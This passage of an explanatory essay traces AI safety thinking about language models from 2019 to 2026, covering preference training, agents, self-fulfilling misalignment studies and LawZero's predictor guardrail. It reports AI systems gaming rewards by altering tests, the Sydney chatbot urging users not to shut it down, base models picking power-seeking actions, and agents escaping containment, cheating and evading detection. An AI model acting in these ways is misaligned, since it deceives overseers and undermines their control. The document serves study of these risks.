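- an entry on recent progress, which calls models such as GPT-2 "eerily good at capturing language".

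Together they total 75 words, less than 1% of the text. Only the list entry on preferences and the remark on self-confirming predictions concern the safety of such models. Shah's list of progress in reinforcement learning has six entries, including programs that play StarCraft and Dota and a robot hand that sometimes solves a Rubik's cube.

The total depends on which systems are counted. Counting every system that only predicts or answers questions would add Shah's section on oracles, his account of debate (in which two AI systems argue before a human judge) and much of his discussion of Christiano's plan to split questions among many assistants. Safety researchers were thus working on question-answering in the abstract, and some of that work would suit language models, but few of them were examining the kind of predictor that developers were building.

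The other survey is the 2019 edition of an annual literature review for people who want to donate to AI safety organisations. Its entries for the organisations include individual summaries of 65 works. None of the titles or summaries mentions a language model or self-supervised learning. Many of the works are about different subjects, such as asteroids, animal feed and population ethics. The reviewer labels 19 as technical work on AI, and about two thirds of these concern agents that act for reward or systems that infer a reward from someone's behaviour.

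The reviewer did mention GPT-2 in general remarks on two organisations. One remark discussed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The other praised Ought, a small research group testing Christiano's ideas, for using GPT-2 instead of people to answer the parts of a question that had been split up.

Both surveys are selective. Shah left out areas he had not followed, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. GPT-2 was also less than a year old at the end of 2019, which left little time to publish research on it. The small numbers support Janus's claim that language models received little attention, but we cannot tell from them whether researchers had considered language models and rejected them or had never considered them.

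### OpenAI trains GPT-2 on people's preferences

Shah's 11 words on natural-language preferences refer to the most important counterexample to the charge. In September 2019, a group at OpenAI that included Christiano and Amodei published an experiment that used people's judgements to change how GPT-2 wrote. The researchers wanted to try safety methods on machines that talk to people, since earlier work on learning from preferences had mostly used simulated robots and video games.

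They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People saw the beginning of a text with four possible continuations and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each continuation a score r so that the chance of a person picking continuation i was

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

With invented scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first continuation would have a 61% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to raise its score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

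R = r − β log(π / ρ).

Here π is the probability that the adjusted model gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.2 and a continuation scores 2. If the adjusted model writes it 20 times as often as the original, the penalty is 0.6 and the net score is 1.4. If the adjusted model writes it a million times as often, the penalty is about 2.8 and the net score is about −0.8. Without such a penalty, the model could come to produce strange text that happens to get a high score from the reward model.

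Training with 5,000 comparisons gave good results on two style tasks, continuing a passage in a cheerful tone and continuing it with vivid physical description. Summarising took 60,000, with ambiguous results. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the article while skipping its irrelevant opening. People rated these summaries very highly, perhaps because they were judging by simple rules of thumb and copied sentences are easy to check.

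A programming error produced a more alarming result by reversing the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Training then pushed the model toward the continuations that people would like least, while keeping its English fluent. People had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else.

This was safety research on a language model, done eight months before GPT-3 by people who had the model and the computers to train it. It does not answer Janus's complaint about conceptual work, because it used reinforcement learning to change an existing predictor and did not examine what a much better predictor would be like.

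A discussion under *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* shows how unfamiliar the approach still was. One reader was surprised that alignment researchers had given so little attention to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), since it was the most common way of teaching existing systems what people value. The reply was that labelling everything people care about would cost too much. The reader expected that as learning from unlabelled data improved, people would need to provide only a few labels. OpenAI's experiment had already worked this way, because GPT-2 had learned English from unlabelled web pages before anyone compared its outputs.

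### Did people think predictors were harmless?

What safety researchers wrote about systems that only predict was mostly warnings, which suggests that any neglect of language models did not come from thinking prediction harmless. Yudkowsky gave such a warning in 2008, and Armstrong and Christiano later did the same. Even Karnofsky warned about the tool AI he had proposed. Shah's review repeats the warning that self-confirming predictions can be "arbitrarily bad".

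The exceptions are minor. One forum user defended OpenAI's work on GPT-2 as "neutral or good". The donors' review expressed doubt that GPT-2 could do much harm, but the doubt concerned that particular model, and the review called OpenAI's caution a noble effort.

Gurkenglas and Byrnes came closest to thinking predictors were safe, and they were also among the few who proposed uses for them. Both wrote about language models partly because they accepted the claim that predictors do not plan.

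The standard argument for AI risk may still have indirectly led people to overlook language models. Shah began his account of AI risk with this argument, which holds that systems with goals apply a great deal of optimisation and that this leads to extreme outcomes. People who learned the subject this way knew what to ask about a system with goals but had no obvious questions about one that seemed to have none, so they could ignore GPT-2 without having judged it harmless.

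### Fear of speeding up AI

Some researchers did hold work back for fear of its effects. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them. After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, outside researchers at least partly reproduced it, and researchers from OpenAI and the institute persuaded them not to release their version.

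This worry gave people a reason not to build or spread better language models, but much less reason to keep quiet about what might go wrong with one. Demski worked at the institute, and he published his arguments about manipulative predictors in 2019. The policy also covered all of the institute's research, and the announcement did not single out language models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the private research concerned prediction. Still, most of the people in the surveys worked elsewhere and published freely on other subjects.

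### Access, money and habit

Until late 2019, researchers outside OpenAI and its chosen partners could work only with the smaller versions of GPT-2. They could not have trained a large model themselves. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI that year, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest group working purely on alignment according to the donors' review, spent $6 million in total. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access to the outputs. Experiments on language models were therefore concentrated at the organizations that had the models. The preference experiment fits this pattern well.

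Lack of access to large models does not explain the shortage of theory. Byrnes developed his proposals without one, and much of the technical work in the donors' review consists of proofs, causal diagrams and small grid worlds that would run on a laptop. People with those skills could have written about the limit of prediction, but they mostly wrote about agents.

Training and habit probably help explain why safety researchers paid little attention to language models. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, a talk that drew on his review, Shah described his own research as what happens when you try deep reinforcement learning in environments that involve humans. His group at Berkeley specialised in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from how they behave. The donors' review had topic labels for reinforcement learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement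 learning, but none for language models.

Readers' experience with language models, as well as their training, affected how they received Janus's essay. One reader who agreed with most of it thought its claims had been obvious to anyone who had used language models. The claims were new to LessWrong readers who knew the theory of utility maximisers but had little practice with real systems. Nostalgebraist, who had used the models a great deal, also found the essay obvious at first. He later valued it because it gave him one name for mistakes he had been refuting one at a time.

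### Too weak to matter

First-hand accounts best support a simpler explanation, that people did not imagine language models getting much better. Around 2016 Janus was training small networks that wrote imitation Shakespeare one character at a time, and enjoyed the occasional line that made sense. Janus did not consider what would happen if such networks kept improving, and later called this a "huge mistake". Janus's mind did not change until GPT-3. Janus also asked Andrej Karpathy, whose 2015 article had made these networks popular, whether he had considered the question at the time. Karpathy had not, and could not say why.

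Comments on GPT-2 from the time show the same attitude. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that GPT-2 did not know how many legs a dog has and often contradicted itself within a sentence. Another observed that its longer pieces turned into nonsense after a few hundred words, and that a child who has seen one deer can recognise the next, whereas an AI would need many examples. A third thought it could choose words but had solved none of the hard problems of meaning. But one person called GPT-2 a massive advance, and another, after playing a text adventure game built on it, thought it would not need to get much better to replace the lower end of formulaic fiction.

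The criticisms of GPT-2 were mostly accurate, but they described only that model. OpenAI had reported in February 2019 that scores rose steadily as its models grew, so anyone who extended the trend had reason to consider a model without GPT-2's faults. The few who did so in 2019, such as the forum users who imagined a superhuman language model solving the alignment problem, began arguing about its safety almost at once.

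People who expected reinforcement learning to reach AGI first could also put off studying language models, even if they believed the models would become powerful one day. In 2019 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published a rough estimate of whether deep reinforcement learning could produce AGI, and concluded that it was not a credible route in the near term. The donors' review lists no similar estimate for self-supervised learning.

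Janus had similar expectations before GPT-3. Janus believed that computers would eventually simulate intelligent people, and took seriously the idea that our own world might be a simulation. But Janus assumed that such simulations would come only after superintelligence, unless somebody first learned to copy a human brain in detail.

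## 2023 to 2026: agents trained from language models, set against the early claims

Before 2020, safety writers argued about predictors that nobody had turned into agents. Developers began doing so in earnest in 2023, and by 2026 companies were using agents first trained on next-token prediction. The early claims can now be compared with working systems, though the evidence is hard to interpret because companies change several things at once between models.

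### How a base model becomes an agent

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes agents as "LLMs [large language models] calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". To build one from a base model, developers train the model further and then write the loop.

In instruction training, the model learns to predict good responses in stored conversations. The loss is still the log loss, but the text now consists of requests and helpful answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred. OpenAI's 2019 experiment on GPT-2 needed a separate reward model for this. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without one. For each answer, let d be log(π/ρ), where π is the probability that the adjusted model gives the answer and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. If d₁ belongs to the preferred answer and d₂ to the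 rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β(d₁ − d₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Before this training starts, π equals ρ, so both values of d are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if the model doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's.

These stages use far less text than the predictive one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built small models by a fairly standard process. They trained the models to predict 550 billion tokens, then trained them on about 4 billion tokens of instruction data (less than 1% as much text) and 270,000 preference pairs.

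Leading companies now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its weights θ after each one. In the simplest version,

θ ← θ + η(r − b) Σ ∇ log π(token | everything before it),

where η is the step size, r is the attempt's reward, b is the average reward, and the sum runs over every token that the model wrote. Without the factor (r − b), this would be ordinary predictive training on the model's own text. Suppose three attempts out of ten pass the tests. Each successful attempt then has a weight of 0.7 and each failed one −0.3, so training makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including a command that the model wrote an hour before the tests ran.

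Reinforcement learning on tasks changes the 2019 argument about manipulation. Interstice and Demski had argued that gradient descent on a prediction loss gives an output no credit for its consequences. Reinforcement learning does give this credit, which is why developers use it. It also rewards results that the developers didn't want. For example, the reward r is still 1 if an attempt passes because the model altered the tests.

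The loop itself needs no training:

1. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line.
2. The model writes some text. If the text asks for a tool, the program runs it.
3. The program adds the result to the text and calls the model again.
4. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program stops it.

This is nearly the same as the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011. Today's loops can be elaborate. Willison quotes Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a code editor, on running hundreds of agents at once on one project. Some agents planned, others did the work, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents wrote over a million lines of code.

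An agent of this kind breaks most of the constraints that Byrnes proposed in 2019. It does more than answer questions, its outputs affect its later inputs, and developers train it on the results of its actions.

### Did agency come from reinforcement learning?

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, April 2023) asked EA Forum readers to judge the 2012 dispute between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. The answers also record what people thought of language models just before agents became common. One reader, who had expected a system to need agency to become so capable, called the systems of the day useful for far more than the tool camp had expected, "but they are also extremely non-agentic". Evidence offered in the thread was that testers at ARC Evals, an organisation that checks models for dangerous abilities, had to prod GPT-4 into doing things that a system with even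 rudimentary agency should have done unprompted.

Another reader disagreed, because the models predict people and people are agents. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had tried to persuade users not to let it be shut down. Nobody had wanted it to do this, and rewarding a chatbot for staying switched on would make little sense. It seems more likely that the model was writing what a threatened character would say, though outsiders could not rule out some effect of its later training.

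Tice and colleagues give better evidence because they tested base models. They described a situation to the model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered two actions. One was what the developers would want. The other, which they called misaligned, would help the AI keep running, gain resources or preserve its goals. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. A base model that had never received reward chose the misaligned action in 45% of the questions based on articles about AI.

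A model guessing at random would choose the power-seeking action 50% of the time, so the 45% rate does not show a strong preference for power. But the rate depended heavily on the training text, falling to 9% in one version. Predictive training had therefore given the models different expectations about what an AI does, and those expectations determined which action they picked. The models were too weak to carry out any of these actions.

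LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces "implicit agency" to both prediction and reward. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. A model can acquire it by imitating human drives during predictive training, or by learning to win approval afterwards. LawZero's overview of the subject also lists affordances, the available ways of acting on the world, as one of the things agency depends on. The loop supplies affordances without changing the model's weights.

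How much of the predictor survives reinforcement learning depends partly on whether training includes a penalty like the one in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. The model that does best on r − β log(π/ρ) has a simple form:

π(x) is proportional to ρ(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

This is Bayes' rule, with the old predictor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the original model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that complying earns a reward of 2 and refusing earns 0. With β at 1, the trained model complies 45% of the time, so the original predictor still matters a good deal. With β at 0.2, the trained model complies 99.96% of the time, and the original predictor hardly matters. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accordingly treated training with such a penalty as a way of asking the predictor a narrower question,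 but they were unsure whether models trained on human feedback were best described as predictors at all.

A controlled test would run a base model and the versions produced by each later stage of training in the same tool loop, and measure how long each pursues a goal and how it responds to obstacles. Comparing commercial releases cannot isolate the effect of training, because a new release may also be larger or have better tools. The limited evidence is consistent with prediction teaching a model how various kinds of agent behave, and reinforcement learning making it act reliably as one of them over a long task. Gwern and Shah were right to expect reinforcement learning to matter, but anyone who concluded that a system without it would have no agency at all was wrong.

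### Did people turn tools into agents for economic reasons?

Karnofsky had changed his mind long before West's question. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons to ignore the risk, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate. After meeting machine learning researchers in San Francisco, he found that they were mostly uninterested in the subject and had no particular counterargument. None used his tool argument. He had also expected them to ignore or dismiss Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and was surprised by its positive reception.

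The longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. Karnofsky had thought that tools would probably be at least as easy to build as agents, and that people would probably be able to see how an algorithm reached its answer. Deep learning and reinforcement learning changed his mind on both points. He still considered tools an option, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

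Karnofsky changed his view in 2016, four years before GPT-3. The first widely used general systems were closer to his 2012 picture than to his 2016 one, since they answered in text and left the action to people. They remained tools in that sense only briefly. A commenter in the LessWrong thread credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's 2016 prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could for the money.

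A reader on the EA Forum made a similar judgement, but would admit to having been very wrong if the best systems in 2028 were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without people, and could not learn as they went, even though nobody had coordinated to prevent agents. Systems in Cursor's experiment have already taken long series of actions without people. Learning on the job remains weaker, because a model's weights normally stay fixed after release.

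In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport argued that agents had failed to become the digital employees promised for that year. He quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought language models would never be capable of this, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who preferred to speak of a "Decade of the Agent". The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, had predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025 but that many companies would still fit them into their work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group judged this broadly accurate and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can use agents that cannot replace its staff.

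Progress then exceeded at least one careful forecast. It is usually measured by the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that their mid-January prediction of the year's time horizon for software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Longer tasks strengthen Gwern's economic argument, because an agent that works for hours loses more by stopping for approval at every step.

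Commercial pressure favours agents that do the work of the firms paying for them. Gwern's argument therefore implies that there will be demand for agents that their owners can control, but not that anyone knows how to build them.

Writers in the LessWrong thread were optimistic about this in 2023. One reader recalled a story that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had told about six years earlier, based on Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom. Mickey programs the broom to maximize the probability that the cauldron is full, so it floods the room to raise that probability slightly and resists anyone who tries to stop it. The reader thought that a robot running a language model could simply fill the cauldron, using common sense and stopping if asked. The reader argued that if Soares's story were basically right, GPT-4 should already fail foolishly in many cases by taking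 instructions too literally, and that it mostly didn't.

Another reader attributed the common sense to the predictive stage, in which a model learns what people mean by what they write. Byrnes had expected this benefit in 2019, and it is a point in favour of starting with prediction. But predictive training helps with only one of the story's two problems. It teaches a model what "fill the cauldron" means without ensuring that the model will act on that meaning after further training has rewarded it for a score.

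In 2026 several companies' agents went beyond what anyone had authorised them to do. Bengio wrote that September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that nobody had specified. Agents that cheat to get a better result are closer to Soares's broom than the optimists expected. It seems unlikely that the agents misunderstood their tasks, since a system that tries to avoid detection usually has some idea of what its operators would object to.

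### How the training text affects the later agent

Someone who accepts that a base model has no plans of its own might still worry about what it passes on to the agent developers build from it. Tice and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous, an effect they called self-fulfilling misalignment.

They trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on an ordinary collection of web text. For the second, they removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which made up about 9% of the text. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary collection plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. In these documents, an AI in a difficult situation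 chose the misaligned action in the third model's set and the aligned action in the fourth's.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write the test's 4,174 questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. They wrote synthetic documents only for situations in the article questions, so the 1,503 textbook questions show whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Base model's training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
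|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behavior had the largest effect. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model learns about the temptation and the refusal together. Removing discussion of AI helped less, perhaps because the model then knew little about such situations. Adding examples of bad behavior moved the score on the article questions to about the level of guessing and had no effect on the textbook questions. This is weak support for the idea that gloomy writing makes models worse.

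Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same instruction and preference training. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model given bad examples throughout its training ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it.

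The timing of the good examples mattered little. After this further training, the rate was 13.2% if the good examples had appeared throughout base-model training and 15.2% if they had appeared only in the last 1%. A company could therefore train a model it already has on such documents. Adding them lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Timing did matter for the bad examples. Adding them late could leave a model more misaligned even after the further training, whereas adding them throughout had not.

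Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers did only one for each condition, and some differences may be chance. The test asked models to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers also did no reinforcement learning on tasks, the stage that seems most likely to override what a model learned from reading. The 9% figure shows that predictive training can shape an assistant's answers, but not that the effect would survive in a commercial agent.

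Still, the result introduces a kind of self-confirming prediction that Armstrong did not discuss. He considered cases where a predictor's announcement changed what people did, whereas here people's predictions about AI become training data and change what the AI does. Safety writers contribute to this data, including through the older literature on agents that seek power. It is unclear how much harm this does, since bad examples spread throughout training did no lasting damage in the study, but bad examples added late could. The study gives stronger support for writing stories in which an AI behaves well.

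Further training can also make a model misaligned even when its predictive training was good. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a well-behaved model can become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data, such as computer code with undisclosed security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment, and later researchers also found it in realistic training. One explanation draws on Janus's distinction between a predictor and its characters. A model trained on a great deal of writing about people may predict that someone who secretly writes dangerous code would do other bad things, and then continue in that character. On this view, the same knowledge that gives a model common sense also lets a small change in training affect its behavior broadly. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

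The no-harm claim is therefore hard to defend even for a predictor trained on fixed data and never connected to a tool. The predictor's predictions about how AI behaves, good or bad, can carry over to any model developers train from it.

### Predicting people and avoiding AIs

These problems arise from training the predictor further, so one response is to leave it as a predictor and use it carefully. Hubinger and colleagues developed this approach in detail and called it the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

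They began with an idea from Christiano and his colleagues, who had imagined a system that predicts what a camera will record. The system models the room and the camera but forecasts only the recording. If a thief steals a diamond and puts up a screen showing a picture of it, the forecast looks the same as if the diamond were still there. Choosing the action with the best predicted recording is therefore dangerous, because that action might tamper with the camera.

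A language model's "camera" is the process that collects its training data, from the events that people write about to the program that copies web pages. A prompt serves as evidence that this camera has recorded a certain text, and the model infers what kind of world would produce it. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Similarly, if the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then the date a year later, the model must infer what the researcher did during the year. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get useful research from the model this way.

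For this to be safe, they wanted the system to meet several conditions:

- The model only predicts. It is not a planner pretending to be a predictor.
- It is myopic, so it makes each prediction as good as possible and never makes one worse to help a later one.
- It has a fixed, physical idea of what its camera is.
- People ask it to predict what humans would write, ideally in a world without powerful AI, and never what an AI would write.

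Byrnes had proposed a version of the last condition in 2019, to prevent self-confirming predictions. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried that the predicted AI would be malicious. A predictor that accurately imitates a hostile superintelligence would produce the same kind of text, even though the predictor itself does not have the goal of harming anyone. The usual chatbot format, in which the model predicts the next line after "AI:", violates this condition.

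The rule is also easy to break by accident. Suppose someone prompts the model with the title of a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated this year. The model has to explain how such a text could exist. With invented numbers, say that the chance of human researchers producing it this year is 1 in 10 million, and the chance that a secretly built AI produced it to deceive people is 1 in a million. Given that the text exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is

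0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0000001), or about 91%.

If the prompt describes a useful but ordinary advance that human researchers have a 1 in 100 chance of producing this year, the probability that an AI wrote it falls to about 0.01%. The more impressive the requested work, the less safe it is to assume that the model is predicting a person.

Asking for work from the future avoids this improbability, but the future may contain many powerful AIs, and the model may not treat a prompt with a future date as text from the future. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it dated 2100. They suggested labelling every training document with its date and web address,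 so that a prompt could specify both, or training the model on documents in date order, so that it always learns to predict later documents from earlier ones.

In their simplest experiment, they gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, Christiano's research organisation, it wrote an introduction stating that the report would present one. The output doesn't show whether the second text is the model's best attempt or only what a report with that title would be likely to say. Karnofsky's critics had raised a similar problem when they asked how a user would check a tool's explanation.

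The same caution applies to models that reason in writing before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that anyone who trusts this reasoning assumes the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at every step.

### A predictor can surpass the people it predicts

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that training a model to predict people does not stop at human-level intelligence. He supposed that somewhere on the web there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The person who wrote the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict the next number, which can be extremely hard.

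Ordinary text contains milder versions of this. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well requires knowing more than the scientists did beforehand. A person may spend an hour writing rap battle lyrics, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed and fairly small number of steps. Predicting a person's mistakes also differs from making them, since an actress who knows you well enough to guess every error you will make is not as error-prone as you are.

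Several readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. Yudkowsky had said that predicting text is harder than being a human. Critics replied that being a human has no upper limit on performance either, because a more intelligent person would do better at almost everything people try to do. They also objected that the title describes the models, while the argument concerns only the task they are trained on. In the discussion, Yudkowsky accepted a more modest reading, that the prediction loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That reading leaves open whether a particular network can improve that far, and nobody expects one to factorise very large numbers.

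The modest reading of the argument is convincing and counts against the no-route claim. It also makes it less obvious that Hubinger and colleagues' proposal is safe. A model that writes like a kind researcher may think quite differently from one, as an actress differs from her role, and people would be relying on the model to keep playing the role. One later reviewer thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped training models on human text alone.

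### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative is to build a predictor on purpose and change what it predicts. He launched LawZero in June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for other companies' agents. When an agent proposes an action a, the guardrail would block it if

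P(harm | a) > τ,

where τ is a threshold set by people.

Risks below such a threshold add up when agents work for a long time. If τ is 1 in 10,000 and an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, each with an estimated risk just below τ, it will take about one harmful action every two days on average, even if the estimates are perfect. A stricter threshold would block more harmless actions, and customers would be tempted to relax it.

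In mid-2026 Bengio and his colleagues published a mathematical argument for the Scientist AI design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Scientist AI learns to separate "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". If a web page states that the Moon landing was a hoax, a language model learns to write such sentences in similar places. Scientist AI is instead supposed to look for the hypothesis that best explains why somebody wrote it. This would address Janus's complaint that a model of text is not an oracle, because the system would report its estimate of what is true rather than what people tend to write.

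The other choice is consequence invariance, which means that training rewards a prediction for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what the prediction causes in the world. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles web searches and other tool use. Byrnes and interstice relied on the same property in 2019 when they argued that fixed data give a predictor no reason to manipulate anyone, and LawZero makes it a design requirement.

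LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to give coordinated dishonest answers to many different questions, and the training doesn't encourage this and penalises the errors it would require. Suppose, for illustration, that a scheme needs ten particular false answers and that the system gives each one by accident 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause, such as an inner optimiser or a mistaken theory of the world.

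Consequence invariance is also harder to maintain than it looks, because LawZero would have to enforce it on every decision about which version of Scientist AI to keep, as well as on the loss function. If LawZero chose between versions by customer satisfaction, it would be running an outer search like the one that produced manipulation in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

When a guardrail predicts harm and blocks an action, people never see what the action would have done. If developers later train the guardrail on outcomes, they will also have a data problem, because they will have outcomes only for the actions it allowed. The remedy Chen and colleagues found for Karnofsky's tool, sometimes picking an option at random, would be unacceptable here because it could mean carrying out a suspected cyberattack.

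LawZero says its argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover misuse by people, unintentional mistakes by the predictor, or larger agents that contain the predictor. The last exclusion is serious because companies are under commercial pressure to build such agents. One of the EA Forum readers had already made the general objection in 2023, arguing that any system that produces better plans than people can is dangerous because the plans work, whatever its makers call it. Defenders of oracles reply that an honest forecast does not change to suit the forecaster's goals, while an agent's output does. This reply is good as long as people read the answers and decide for themselves, but it is weaker if they ask for a robot's control program and install whatever comes back.

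The proposal now has considerable support but has not yet been tested much. In July 2026 LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI. In September the governments of Canada and Germany awarded the organisation CAN$300 million (about US$216 million), according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. In November the Canadian site Be Giant still described Scientist AI as under construction. LawZero has proposed experiments to check the assumptions in its mathematical argument, and says it is currently researching how to extend the predictor into agents.
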